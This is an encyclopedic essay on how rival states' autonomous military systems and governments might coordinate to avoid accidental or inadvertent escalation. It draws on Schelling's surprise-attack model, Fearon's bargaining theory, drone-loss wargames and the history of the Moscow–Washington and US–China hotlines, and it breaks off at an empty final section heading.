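# Coordination and Crisis Signalling Between Opposing Autonomous Military Systems

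## Background: autonomous controllers and the ways a crisis can escalate

Coordination between opposing autonomous military systems means that machines belonging to rival states exchange information, or follow common rules, when they meet. Its purpose is only to prevent collisions, mistaken shots and wars that begin with a software fault. Neither state gains from these, even though they remain rivals and each may be preparing to defeat the other. The subject combines two older ones, crisis management between governments, which produced hotlines and rules for warships during the Cold War, and the engineering of machines that act without waiting for a person.

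Armed forces are buying autonomous systems in large numbers. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025), a report from a Harvard Kennedy School study group, cites an estimate that world military spending on AI doubled from $4.6 billion in 2022 to $9.2 billion in 2023, and a forecast that it will reach $38.8 billion by 2028. Concern about how these systems would react to each other predates most of that spending. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2018), an American digital-rights organisation, saw the greatest risk of military AI in the interactions between systems, which it expected to be impossible to model and liable to fail catastrophically. It thought this was true within a single military and even more important between the militaries of opposing nations.

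### Who decides, the software or a person

An autonomous military controller is software that decides, within limits set by its commanders, how military equipment moves, senses, defends itself or fires. The term includes software that only steers a patrol boat and has no access to its gun, which can still start an incident by ramming another vessel.

Writers disagree about how capable software must be before it counts as "autonomous". An essay on The Forge, an Australian Defence website, reserves the word for systems that use AI to choose targets, learn and adapt, and calls remotely piloted drones and machines with fixed routines "automated". *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) takes a different test from the International Committee of the Red Cross and the US Department of Defense, under which an autonomous weapon system is one that selects and engages targets without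 human input at the time. By that test, autonomous weapons have existed for decades, and some anti-radar missiles qualify. The second test is more useful here because an opponent has to deal with whatever the machine may do without human input, and a crude routine can open fire as easily as a trained neural network can.

Commanders can divide the work between software and people in three ways:

- *Approval* (a human "in the loop"). The controller marks a target or a manoeuvre and waits. Unless a person agrees, nothing happens.
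- *Veto* (a human "on the loop"). The controller displays what it is about to do and does it unless a person stops it in time. Silence counts as consent.
- *Delegation* (a human "outside the loop"). Commanders fix the limits beforehand, such as an area, a period or a class of target, and the controller acts alone inside them.

The level of human control is set separately for each function, so one machine can combine all three levels. A boat might navigate on its own, switch on its jammer unless a human vetoes it, and fire only with human approval.

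A human veto relies on people to monitor a machine, which they do badly. The essay on The Forge cites evidence that operators in this role trust the machine too much and miss its rare errors. In 1972 the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 was focused on a faulty landing-gear light and missed a slow descent that the autopilot had begun. The aircraft flew into the Everglades and 101 people died. Speed adds to the difficulty, and Wood and colleagues expect that as one commander directs more machines at a faster tempo, militaries will come to see the human as a bottleneck and push to reduce the human role.

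*A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks, 2023) describes a 2012 Pentagon directive that requires designs to allow humans "appropriate" oversight of the use of force. That standard does not by itself exclude any of the three arrangements. Sacks, a captain in the US Marine Corps Reserve, finds China's position more ambiguous because Beijing called for a binding United Nations protocol against autonomous weapons in 2016, then in 2017 issued the AI plan on which its own development of them is based. In 2023, he saw both countries as hesitant to deploy fully autonomous lethal weapons.

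### How far fielded systems go

Most of the autonomy now in use comes at the end of a mission, and Wood and colleagues call it "last mile" autonomy. In one form, people choose the area and the kind of target, and the weapon makes the final selection. In the other, a person flies the weapon, and the software takes over only if the connection fails.

Ukrainian drones are the best example of autonomy as a fallback. Russian jamming cuts the link between pilot and drone, so Ukrainian firms sell modules that can finish the attack without the link. One manufacturer, TAF Drones, advertises precise targeting even after communication is lost or while the target is moving. The same drone can therefore switch from human to autonomous control without any outward sign to an opponent, whose own jamming may have caused the switch.

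South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile, made by Hanwha Aerospace, can lock on to fixed targets without its operator in an emergency. Its developers trained the algorithm that does this on more than 800,000 image frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that this would amount to between 3.7 and 9.25 hours of film, depending on the frame rate, and ask whether that is enough for a lethal weapon. The comparison is loose because well-chosen stills vary more than consecutive film frames, and they concede that the images were probably chosen carefully. Their doubt about reliability still holds, because outsiders can't work out the algorithm's error rate from the manufacturer's training figure.

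Autonomy over a whole mission is mostly still in development. The German company Helsing gave its Centaur software full control of a Saab Gripen E fighter, with a human on board to supervise, in a test of air combat against a second, piloted Gripen. Mishra and colleagues describe the US Navy's introduction of uncrewed surface vessels and small reconnaissance craft as a way to reach contested waters without risking crews. However, an operator ashore may still make every decision to fire from an uncrewed vessel.

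The current position in missile defence and cyber defence is harder to establish from outside. Wood and colleagues warn that states classify much of the design of advanced military systems, and that discussion of the more secret ones relies on educated guesswork.

### Deliberate, accidental and inadvertent escalation

Escalation is deliberate when a government or commander chooses to make a conflict more violent or to widen it. In February 2018 an armed Iranian drone flew from Syria into Israeli airspace, and Israel shot it down and struck the base that had launched it. Syrian missiles then brought down an Israeli F-16, and Israel responded by striking Syrian air defences and positions near Damascus. Although the exchange began with a drone, people chose its steps, and it stopped after Russia intervened.

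Accidental escalation occurs when an event nobody intended, such as a malfunction or an unauthorised shot, makes a conflict worse. The usual example is the destruction of Iran Air Flight 655 in July 1988. According to The Forge, the automated Aegis air-defence system aboard the cruiser USS *Vincennes* misidentified the airliner as an attacking fighter, and the crew fired despite conflicting data, killing 290 people. The US government called it an accident. Iran's leaders treated it as an act of aggression, and Ayatollah Khomeini urged Iranians to go to the front and fight America. Yet Iran accepted a United Nations ceasefire resolution about two weeks later, so the case is better evidence of how the other side may interpret an accident than of escalation itself.

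Inadvertent escalation occurs when one side makes a conflict worse by deliberately doing something it did not know would cross the opponent's line. In 2019 Iran shot down an American RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, apparently expecting that destroying an uncrewed aircraft would change little. President Trump ordered a retaliatory strike but cancelled it less than an hour before it was due, and the United States instead launched a cyberattack on Iranian radar and missile batteries. If that was Iran's reasoning, it meant to shoot down the drone but misjudged where the American line lay.

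Accidental, inadvertent and deliberate escalation call for different remedies. After an accident, the side at fault needs to give a quick explanation that the other side believes. To prevent inadvertent escalation, information has to reach a side before it crosses the other's line. Neither remedy does much to stop a government that has decided to escalate.

It is unclear whether uncrewed machines make escalation more likely. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, whose wargames and surveys the essay on The Forge reviews, found that losing a drone tends to provoke milder retaliation than losing a crewed aircraft. The essay stresses moral hazard, where commanders take risks with or against machines that they would not take with pilots' lives. The lower stakes of losing a drone may lead to more provocations but milder responses to each, and the net effect could go either way. The essay's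 drone incidents involve aircraft it classes as automated, with people making the important decisions, so they are weak evidence of how two autonomous controllers would act towards each other.

### Crisis signals and confidence-building measures

A crisis signal is a message or action meant to tell an opponent what the sender intends to do or will tolerate. In 1961 the United States sent an Army brigade to West Berlin, showing Moscow that an invasion of the city would mean fighting Americans. Sacks points out that a signal succeeds only if the opponent receives it and understands it as the sender meant.

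A state that signals with autonomous weapons must also be able to predict what they will do before it can inform anyone else about them. Sacks illustrates this with an imagined blockade, in which a defender programs its weapons to engage any foreign platform that comes within a set distance and tries to tell an approaching crewed force that the weapons are now in autonomous mode. If the weapons will do as programmed and the message gets through, the defender has a tripwire, which Sacks considers the most stable outcome. If the message gets through but the weapons are unreliable, the defender is bluffing. If the weapons are reliable but the message fails, the attacker is unsure whether the line is real and may cross it, which would be a clear case of inadvertent escalation. If both fail, neither side knows what the weapons will do. Sacks judged in 2023 that the United States and China lacked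 established norms for this kind of signalling.

Confidence-building measures are usually voluntary steps, such as a notification or a shared rule, that states take before a crisis to make their behaviour easier for rivals to predict. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, for instance, states on both sides of the Cold War agreed to give at least 21 days' notice of manoeuvres with more than 25,000 troops, so that an exercise would look less like the start of an invasion.

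### Three kinds of coordination, and which of them exist

Governments can discuss their autonomous systems by explaining doctrine, announcing deployments or, after something has gone wrong, using a hotline, a standing link reserved for crises and incidents. Such coordination exists, but there is little of it on AI. Mishra and colleagues found no global agreement on military AI in late 2025, only overlapping, nonbinding frameworks, though the United States and China reached their own understandings on AI in 2026. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues more broadly that traditional arms control is unprepared for the risks of these systems. It draws mainly on nuclear arms control, while acknowledging that no historical analogy fully captures AI. For a chance meeting between two patrol boats, the Cold War rules for ships and aircraft seem a closer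 precedent.

Machines can also follow rules that both sides agreed on beforehand, without communicating. Ships' crews have long done this, using common navigation rules that determine who gives way and incident agreements that govern how opposing forces behave and signal when they meet. A state can write such rules into its own controllers today. But the existing rules assume a crew that can see a signal, understand it and answer, and they have not yet been fully adapted to software.

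Finally, opposing controllers could exchange messages directly. No rival states are publicly known to have fielded such a link between their combat systems. Merchant ships broadcast their identity, position and course by automatic transponder, and a rival navy's software can read the broadcasts, but these go out to any receiver and involve no arrangement between opposing controllers. Probably no such arrangement exists, though a secret one would be hard to rule out. One is unlikely because both sides would have to agree on message formats and ways of authenticating the sender, for systems whose workings, according to Sacks, Washington and Beijing take particular care to hide.

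### Two groups of patrol boats

In a hypothetical case, states A and B both claim a strait, and each patrols it with a group of uncrewed boats. One of A's boats loses its navigation and turns towards B's group at 30 knots from two nautical miles away. It will reach the group in four minutes, but B's commanders have set their controller to treat any of A's boats that comes within half a nautical mile as an attacker, which will happen in three minutes.

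Under approval, an officer of B has those three minutes to judge a track on a screen. Under a veto, the officer has the same three minutes, but B's boats fire unless someone intervenes. Under delegation, they fire at the half-mile line and B's government learns of it afterwards. In all three cases, B sees a fast boat on a closing course, as it would in an attack. A knows little more than B. Its boat's receiver may be broken, or B may have jammed the satellite signal or be spoofing it by sending false data that appear to come from the genuine satellites.

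Suppose B's boats sink the intruder. The navigation failure was an accident, but B's boats fired on orders that its commanders gave deliberately. If A had privately decided to answer the loss of any boat by striking B's coastal radar, B has crossed a threshold it didn't know about, and a single fault has led from accidental to inadvertent escalation within minutes.

Three minutes would hardly be enough for a call between capitals, although the two governments could have told each other about the half-mile line months before. A shared rule could work in that time. A boat that loses navigation would cut its engine and show an agreed light, and the other side's controller would hold fire on any boat that did so. The rule would fail if the fault that disabled navigation had also disabled the engine control. A direct message reporting lost navigation and locked weapons would cross the strait in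 well under a second, but a boat on its way to attack could send the same message, and B would have to allow for that.

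## Why opponents have reasons to coordinate

Neither state in the strait gains if B's boats sink a vessel that has only lost its navigation. B may still be right to fire, given what it knows, if an attack seems likely enough and waiting could be dangerous enough. The American economist Thomas Schelling asked how two opponents who would both rather leave each other alone could end up fighting out of fear. He set out the problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), written for RAND, an American research organisation, and developed it in his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), first published in 1960.

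### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Schelling imagines a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But either may still shoot, because he suspects that the other is about to shoot, or that the other suspects him of being about to.

Two states with armed drones in range of each other's bases are in much the same position. The table shows the results for one side in arbitrary units, and the results for the other side are the same.

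| | The other side holds | The other side strikes |
|---|---|---|
| This side holds | 0 | −10 |
| This side strikes | −2 | −5 |

Peace is the best result for both sides. A side that strikes an opponent that would have held loses 2, because it starts a war that neither wanted. Holding while the other side strikes is the worst result, because the victim loses much of its force before it can respond.

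If the other side strikes with probability *q*, a side loses 10*q* on average by holding and 5*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + 3*q*, by striking. Striking therefore brings the smaller average loss when 10*q* is greater than 2 + 3*q*, or when *q* exceeds 2/7 (about 29%). Schelling expresses the same condition as a ratio between two mistakes. Attacking wrongly adds 2 to a side's loss and holding wrongly adds 5, so attacking becomes the better choice once the odds that the other side will strike exceed 2 to 5.

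A government can therefore prefer peace, think its opponent will probably hold, and still do better by striking. The opponent can make the same calculation. If A learns that B puts the chance of A striking above 2/7, A becomes certain that B will strike.

One way to keep both sides below the threshold for firing is to exchange information, which changes *q*, each side's estimate of the chance that the other is attacking. Suppose B sees A's boat approaching and puts the chance of an attack at one in three, which is enough to justify firing. If A can convince B that the boat has lost its navigation, and B's estimate falls to one in five, B does better to hold fire. Schelling argued more generally that a state with no plan to attack should want its opponent to know this, even if it keeps many other secrets.

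Survivable forces change the payoffs instead. If B disperses its boats so that it loses 7 rather than 10 when surprised, striking is better only when 2 + 3*q* is less than 7*q*, and the threshold rises from 2/7 to 1/2. B can then hold fire at an estimate of one in three even if A's message never arrives. This second remedy requires no trust, which is a considerable advantage between rivals.

Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, separated these two effects in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960). He defined a government's "critical risk" as the probability of being struck at which it becomes indifferent between striking and waiting, and advised American planners to raise the Soviet Union's critical risk as well as their own. He therefore criticised placing fixed, unprotected American missiles in Europe. They would do little to weaken a well-planned Soviet first strike, because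 Soviet missiles and bombers could destroy them without warning. But they would make an American first strike more damaging, so Moscow would need less evidence of an attack before it preferred to strike first. A large group of strike drones on one exposed airfield would have the same fault.

Large numbers of weapons can discourage a disarming strike if they are hard to destroy together. Schelling supposed that a state needs 100 of its missiles to survive an attack and that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one. The attacker then needs just over 200 missiles to leave fewer than 100 if the state starts with 200, more than 800 if it starts with 400, and more than 2,400 if it starts with 800. Cheap drones spread over many sites could make a disarming strike similarly unpromising, unless they all depend on one command link.

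All this applies only to opponents who prefer peace to a successful surprise attack. If both prefer the attack, each does best to strike whenever it expects to achieve surprise, and reassuring messages are useless. Schelling found that even then both could gain if each visibly reduced its own ability to achieve surprise, because its opponent would have less reason to strike first.

### How a warning threshold can feed the fear

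Schelling tried to derive from rational choice a gradual compounding of fear, in which each side is a little more likely to attack because the other is a little more afraid, but he found that either both sides would choose to attack or neither would. In his version of the game, where the threshold for a first strike is 50%, he gave each side a known 20% chance of attacking irrationally. Both could see that this was too small to justify a first strike, so neither had anything further to fear. When he raised the figure to 80% for one side only, the other would attack in self-defence, and the first, expecting this, would attack too.

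When Schelling added an imperfect warning system to his model, the fear again escalated gradually. Such a system can mistake an attacking aircraft for a seagull or the reverse, and for a given quality of equipment, reducing one error increases the other. A side that grows more worried will accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer attacks. Its opponent then faces a greater chance of being attacked by mistake, so it also accepts more false alarms. Schelling called this the mechanical counterpart of the householder's nervousness.

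The half-mile line in the strait is a setting of this kind. If B moves it out to a mile, B will catch a real attack sooner but will also fire on more boats with broken receivers. A may respond by moving its own line. Suppose each side's chance of firing by mistake is 5% plus some fraction of the other side's chance. If that fraction is one half, both chances settle at 10%. If it is nine-tenths, both settle at 50%, far above the 2/7 at which striking on purpose becomes the better choice, even though the equipment is no worse.

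Both sides would be better off with less sensitive settings, yet each has a reason to keep its own sensitive. An agreement to relax them is hard to enforce because, as Schelling noted, the setting is a rule for future decisions, which an inspector can't see by examining the hardware. A rule written in code is even harder to inspect. Schelling suggested working instead on things an opponent can observe, such as forces with visibly less capacity for surprise, or better warning equipment on both sides. A rich state might even pay for its rival's warning equipment. Similarly, if two partners who distrust each other each keep a padlock on a shared vault and one can't afford his, the other should buy it for him. But a technical improvement that adds security against surprise while causing many more false alarms could leave both sides worse off.

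Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, know of no accidental war, though they do find cases of unintended escalation. They also cite a 1995 article by Dan Reiter whose title includes the claim that preemptive wars "almost never happen". Fear of surprise alone has therefore seldom started a war. But this record comes from crises in which people could wait for more evidence, and a controller with authority to fire may have no such pause. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, gives the example of the Phalanx, a last-ditch gun system on US warships. Crews can set it to engage incoming missiles automatically because the ship could be lost while they wait for approval. He argues that a growing advantage in moving first increases the incentive to field autonomous weapons before working out their strategic effects. Horowitz and colleagues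 expect the greatest tolerance for risky autonomy in states that doubt their nuclear forces would survive a first strike, which are also the states with the lowest thresholds in Schelling's game.

### What each side saves by not fighting

Surprise attack is a special case of a wider puzzle about why wars happen at all. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon starts from the fact that war destroys things that both sides value. The two sides could have agreed to the same settlement without the destruction, so there should be some bargain that both prefer to fighting. This is true even when the losses are small, and even when a government expects to gain more from a war than it will lose.

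Suppose A and B dispute something worth 100, such as the fishing and seabed rights in their strait. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting would cost each side 10. A can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from war, so it prefers any settlement that gives it more than 50. B can expect 40 − 10 = 30 and prefers any settlement that leaves it more than 30, which means A gets less than 70. Every division that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both than fighting. The width of this bargaining range, 20, is the sum of the two sides' costs.

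If the two governments fight with cheap machines instead, the cost to each falls to 2. A will then accept anything above 58, and B will concede anything below 62. A peaceful division is still possible, but the range has shrunk to 4, and so has the total the two governments can save by agreeing on one. They have less to gain by avoiding a fight because the loss of cheap machines is easier to accept.

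The narrow range also leaves less room for misjudgement. Suppose A believes that its chance of winning is 0.75 while B still believes it is 0.6. With costs of 10, A insists on at least 65 and B will concede up to 70, so they can still agree. With costs of 2, A insists on at least 73 and B will concede only 62, so they cannot. At those lower costs, even an estimate of 0.65 would prevent agreement, because A would insist on at least 63.

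The cost of a clash includes more than the price of the boats, though. If a clash that costs each side 2 also has a one-in-ten chance of growing into a war that costs each a further 80, its expected cost to each side is 10, and the range is back to 50–70. For states with cheap machines, then, the main reason to coordinate is that a clash might grow into a war. A government that ignores that risk, or thinks it can always stop in time, will see little point in coordinating.

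### Why the bargain may still fail

If a better bargain always exists, Fearon has to explain why states sometimes miss it. Misjudgment alone doesn't explain this, since states could talk and correct the error. He finds two main obstacles to reaching a bargain.

One reason communication between opponents can fail is that governments have private information about their own strength and resolve, and can get a better deal by exaggerating them. B could truthfully tell A that its boats will fire at half a nautical mile. But if A believes whatever it hears, B would do better to say two miles, which would keep A out of more of the strait. A knows this, so it discounts the claim and may send a boat to find out where the line really is. A better channel would not solve this, because each side could still gain by lying.

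The other obstacle is the inability to commit. Even when both sides know everything relevant, one may have a reason to break the agreement later, and no authority stands above states to enforce it. Fearon treats preemptive war as a problem of this kind. Two states might both prefer a promise not to strike first, but neither can rely on the other to keep it. A promise about software is even harder to rely on, because B could restore its old firing rule overnight without changing how its boats look. States can make such a promise more reliable, but better information alone is not enough. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies the same distinction to rivalry over advanced AI, observing that complete information about motives and capabilities would solve the first problem, while solving the second requires changing the states' incentives.

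Fearon allows for a third possibility, that some disputes can't be divided, but finds it less convincing because states can usually add side-payments or link issues. Powell (2006) argues that such disputes are really commitment problems too.

Autonomous weapons may add another obstacle, since a state can share only what it knows. Leys points out that a military may not be able to predict when its own system would fire first, because of a glitch or because the software has developed a preemptive strategy that its commanders didn't foresee. He doubts that engineers can remove the problem entirely, because a perfectly predictable weapon would be easy for a more adaptable one to defeat. That is probably too strong for the cases that matter most here, because a boat can manoeuvre unpredictably in combat and still always hold fire on a vessel that shows an agreed distress light.

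States also have a reason not to want encounters to be too safe, because, as Schelling warned, too much safety can weaken a threat. He described brinkmanship as deliberately creating a shared risk of war that neither side fully controls. He compared the brink to a slope that gets steeper and more slippery, on which one climber can frighten another who is roped to him without ever deciding to jump. A state losing a local contest may value this risk as its best means of making the opponent stop, and may refuse rules that would remove it.

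Even such a state gains little from the danger created by a broken receiver. This kind of pressure works only if the opponent can end the risk by giving way, and B can do nothing about a fault in A's navigation. Rivals who intend to keep threatening each other can therefore still want to prevent accidents. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, an essay from 1960, Schelling (2005) held that measures against surprise attack are compatible with a national military policy, and that cooperating with a potential enemy can improve a state's own military position. Patell and Guest note that at points in the Cold War the United States shaped its nuclear forces for stability rather than to be able to win a nuclear war.

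### Whether losing machines escalates less than losing people

In the bargaining model, a lost machine is a small cost. The most direct test of whether governments in a crisis see it that way is *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022). Lin-Greenberg's theory, which he calls "remote-controlled restraint", is that leaders respond less aggressively to the loss of a drone because they see less need to damage the attacker's forces or defend their country's reputation for resolve, and because they feel less of the anger that tends to make people want revenge and accept more risk.

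To test his theory, Lin-Greenberg had groups of national security professionals play a wargame in which a rival shoots down an American military aircraft. Each group had to draw up a response. He randomly varied whether the aircraft had a crew, kept everything else in the scenario the same, and repeated the game with different participants. This let him compare the groups' reasoning as well as their decisions. He also ran survey experiments on military officers as a check. The games supported his theory.

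The design is better than a comparison of historical cases, which always differ in more than whether the aircraft had a crew. Its main weakness is that it tests Americans responding to the loss of an American aircraft. Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019) raised the question of whether Chinese or Russian officers would react the same way. Players did not treat crewed and uncrewed aircraft as interchangeable signals. When they could send a B-2 bomber or a similar uncrewed aircraft, some chose the B-2 because risking a crew showed "skin in the game", and many teams asked for both.

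Two real incidents suggest that the effect isn't limited to Americans. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Lin-Greenberg opens with this contrast, which fits his theory, but Moscow might have responded more harshly to any second loss to Turkey so soon after the first.

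Iran destroyed an American RQ-4 Global Hawk drone on 20 June 2019. The drone cost $130 million, more than seven times the $17 million that Lin-Greenberg gives for a crewed MC-12 reconnaissance plane, but President Trump stressed that nobody had been on board and said that a crew "would have made a big, big difference". The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) concludes that the absence of a crew kept the incident from starting a wider war.

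The case supports only the narrow claim that having no crew aboard, and so no casualties, made it easier to stop. The loss still brought the two countries within an hour of an American strike, and Trump had a decision to justify when he gave his explanation.

Critics of drones accept that losing one may matter less than losing a crewed aircraft, but they worry about the number of losses. Lin-Greenberg (2019), in *Remote Controlled Restraint*, reports a widespread fear that weapons that lower the risks and costs of war will lead states to use force more often. Lin-Greenberg (2022) cites research finding that American presidents, security officials and the public are more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft. Opponents can also take more risks around uncrewed aircraft, as a Russian fighter did before it collided with an American MQ-9 drone in 2023.

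Lin-Greenberg largely agrees with the critics about frequency. In *Game of Drones*, a summary of his research for a talk at Stanford University, he argued that substituting drones for crewed aircraft makes conflict between states more frequent but less intense. He and the critics therefore disagree about which effect is larger. If the loss of a drone is one-fifth as likely to start a wider conflict as the loss of a crewed aircraft, replacing crews with drones reduces the danger only if such losses become less than five times as common. Lin-Greenberg's games measure the response to one shootdown, so they can't settle this. They also don't show how a government would respond to repeated shootdowns. A government that ignored nine in a month may decide after the tenth that its restraint has encouraged more.

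The restraint in Lin-Greenberg's games also depended on people, who had time to discuss the loss and cared that nobody had died. An automated controller authorised to return fire will respond to the sinking of an uncrewed boat exactly as it would to that of a crewed one, unless its commanders have written a different rule. Lin-Greenberg suggests that governments may also stay calm because they can disavow or conceal the loss of a drone more easily than the death or capture of a pilot, but they can do this only if an official has the chance to keep quiet before anything else happens. If two states want to keep the milder response to lost machines after automating, they would have to write it into their firing rules, and each would want some assurance that the other had done the same.

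## Hotlines and notification channels between governments

Rival governments have exchanged assurances of this kind for more than sixty years, over lines staffed by people. The oldest line connects Moscow and Washington and came out of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the two governments had no fast private link and relied on embassies, commercial telegrams and radio. Washington needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode a long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offering a settlement. When he accepted the final terms two days later, Radio Moscow broadcast his answer to save time.

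### The Moscow–Washington link

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a direct link in June 1963 and opened it on 30 August. Operators at each end used teleprinters, which print typed text as it arrives, rather than a red telephone. A cable ran from the Pentagon through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, and a radio circuit through Tangier served as a backup.

Each side wrote in its own language and left the translation to the other. Text suited a crisis better than speech because it gave both sides the same record and time to consult advisers. A leader on the telephone has to answer at once, through an interpreter whose mistake may reach the other leader before anyone notices it. Written messages were slower, but the delay seemed acceptable for decisions that would take hours.

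For encryption, each side punched random characters on paper tape and delivered a copy to the other through its embassy. A machine added one random character to each character of the message, and a machine at the other end subtracted it. Operators used each section of tape only once, so an eavesdropper learned nothing. The system also meant that neither government had to show the other its secret cipher equipment. The tape gave some protection against forgery, since a message from anyone without it would decode as gibberish, but someone who guessed the exact wording of a genuine message could alter it in transit.

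The American and Soviet hotline operators sent each other test messages every hour, the Americans on even hours and the Soviets on odd ones. They chose non-political passages, such as extracts from Shakespeare and Mark Twain. The tests kept the operators in practice and exposed faults quickly, which mattered because the cable could be damaged by accident, as when a Finnish farmer cut it with his plough.

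The link proved useful in June 1967, during the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours, when about twenty messages crossed it. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, in what Israel called a mistake, and an American carrier launched aircraft towards it. Soviet or Egyptian observers could have mistaken the flight for American entry into the war. President Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were going only to investigate, and asked him to tell the proper parties. Kosygin passed the message to Egypt. In this simple case of deconfliction, Johnson explained a movement that looked like an attack before anyone had to guess its purpose.

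Two days later Kosygin warned that the Soviet Union might take military action unless Israel halted its advance into Syria. Johnson answered over the link but also moved the Sixth Fleet closer to Syria, expecting Soviet ships to notice. American operators had asked their Soviet colleagues how to address the premier, and their use of the answer, "Comrade Kosygin", that week made Soviet officials wonder whether the president was mocking them.

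The link played a smaller part in the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973. Leonid Brezhnev used it on 23 October to complain that Israel was breaking a ceasefire. The next day he threatened to send Soviet troops unilaterally. This was the most dangerous message of the war, and the Soviet ambassador read it to Henry Kissinger over an ordinary telephone. That night the United States raised the alert level of its forces worldwide and left Moscow to discover the alert for itself. Governments are not obliged to use a hotline, and a leader who wants to frighten an opponent may prefer to move troops and aircraft instead of sending a written message.

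The governments have since modernised the equipment several times. In 1971 they agreed to add satellite circuits, which opened in 1978, and in 1984 they agreed to add fax machines, which could send maps. Since 2008 the two ends have exchanged text by email and chat over a computer network.

### From free text to fixed formats

Governments with a hotline still have to decide when to use it. On 30 September 1971, the day they agreed to add satellite links to their hotline, the United States and the Soviet Union also signed an agreement on accidents that might start a nuclear war. Each side must immediately notify the other of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. It must also give immediate notice if its missile-warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if there are signs of interference with those systems or their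 communications, whenever these could create a risk of nuclear war. Each side also promised advance notice of missile launches that would go beyond its own territory towards the other. The owner of a weapon involved in an accident must try to make it harmless or destroy it.

The clause on interference applies well to the strait. If A's boats lost satellite navigation, an equivalent agreement would require A to report this immediately, before anyone knew whether the cause was a fault or jamming by B or someone else. The agreement also lets the government with the problem judge for itself whether the risk is great enough to report, a weakness that any successor would probably share.

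In September 1987 the two governments agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers to take routine notices off the leaders' link. The centers opened in April 1988, the American one in the State Department and the Soviet one in the defence ministry, and duty officers staff them around the clock. Under an agreement of May 1988, for example, each side must use the centers to notify the other at least 24 hours before it launches a long-range ballistic missile from land or from a submarine. The notice must give the planned date, the launch area and the area of impact.

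Such notices follow fixed formats. The sender picks the type of notice and fills in fields for dates, coordinates and quantities. The receiver knows from the format what each field means in its own language, so there is little to translate or misunderstand. Under New START, the nuclear arms treaty that took effect in 2011, the two sides had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications, or roughly six a day, by the time Russia suspended its participation in February 2023.

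The centres' notices are the closest precedent between rivals for machine-readable messages, but they go from one office to another, mostly concern events planned well in advance, and people decide what to do about them. A format for the strait might have fields for the type of fault, the boat's identity, its position and course, and whether its weapons are locked. Software could fill it in and read it without understanding prose, but the format would not ensure that the contents were true.

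In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres for cyber incidents as well. In October 2016 the Obama administration reportedly used this channel to warn Russia against interfering in the American election, and received a noncommittal reply. The channel was meant to keep either side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but the administration already believed the interference was deliberate.

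### Calls that nobody answers

Hotlines between Washington and Beijing have a worse record. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American reconnaissance aircraft near Hainan island, and for hours Chinese officials did not take the American ambassador's calls. The two defence ministries agreed on a telephone line in 2008. Kurt Campbell, then White House coordinator for Asia, complained in 2021 that such lines had rung unanswered for hours.

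Beijing has also deliberately cut off contact. In August 2022, China cancelled talks between military commanders and between defence officials after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, citing the South China Morning Post, describes this as a suspension of the hotline itself. The two countries agreed in November 2023 to restore the hotline, but used it little afterwards. Talks on safety at sea also stopped in August 2022 and resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*.

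The refusals of February 2023 were more serious because they came during an incident. The United States had shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, and Chinese officials would not take American calls about it. China's defence ministry said Washington had not created a proper atmosphere for dialogue. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* also reports an explanation from Carla Freeman, a China scholar at Johns Hopkins University. She says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days. A duty officer who answers a call before then can therefore do little more than listen.

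Chinese strategists also object to crisis mechanisms on principle, and have compared them to a seat belt that encourages a driver to speed. They argue that if Washington knows a call will sort out any accident, it will send more aircraft and ships near China's coast. Schelling's warning that too much safety can weaken a threat helps explain the objection. But acting on it is dangerous, because a government that grants contact as a reward will withhold it when relations are worst, which is when an accident is most likely to look like an attack.

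An example shows how much a line loses this way. Suppose 100 incidents in the strait look alike, but 80 are accidents and 20 are deliberate attacks. If both sides use the line routinely, the boat's owner reports 72 of the 80 accidents and falsely claims an accident in 5 of the 20 attacks. When the other side receives a report, the chance of an attack is therefore 5 in 77, or about 6%. When it receives no report, the incident is one of the remaining 8 accidents or 15 attacks, so the chance of an attack is about 65%, far above the 29% threshold at which striking became the better choice in the earlier example.

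Now suppose use of the line depends on the political mood, so that the owner reports only 16 of the accidents and makes a false claim in only one of the attacks. A report is as reassuring as before, but it seldom comes. The cases with no report now comprise 64 accidents and 19 attacks, so the chance of an attack when no report comes is 23%, close to the 20% a side would have assumed with no line at all.

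Silence on a hotline that usually works is alarming, so a broken cable could make an accident look like an attack. Hourly tests remove most of that danger, because both sides then know whether the line works before they draw conclusions from silence.

### What a working line needs

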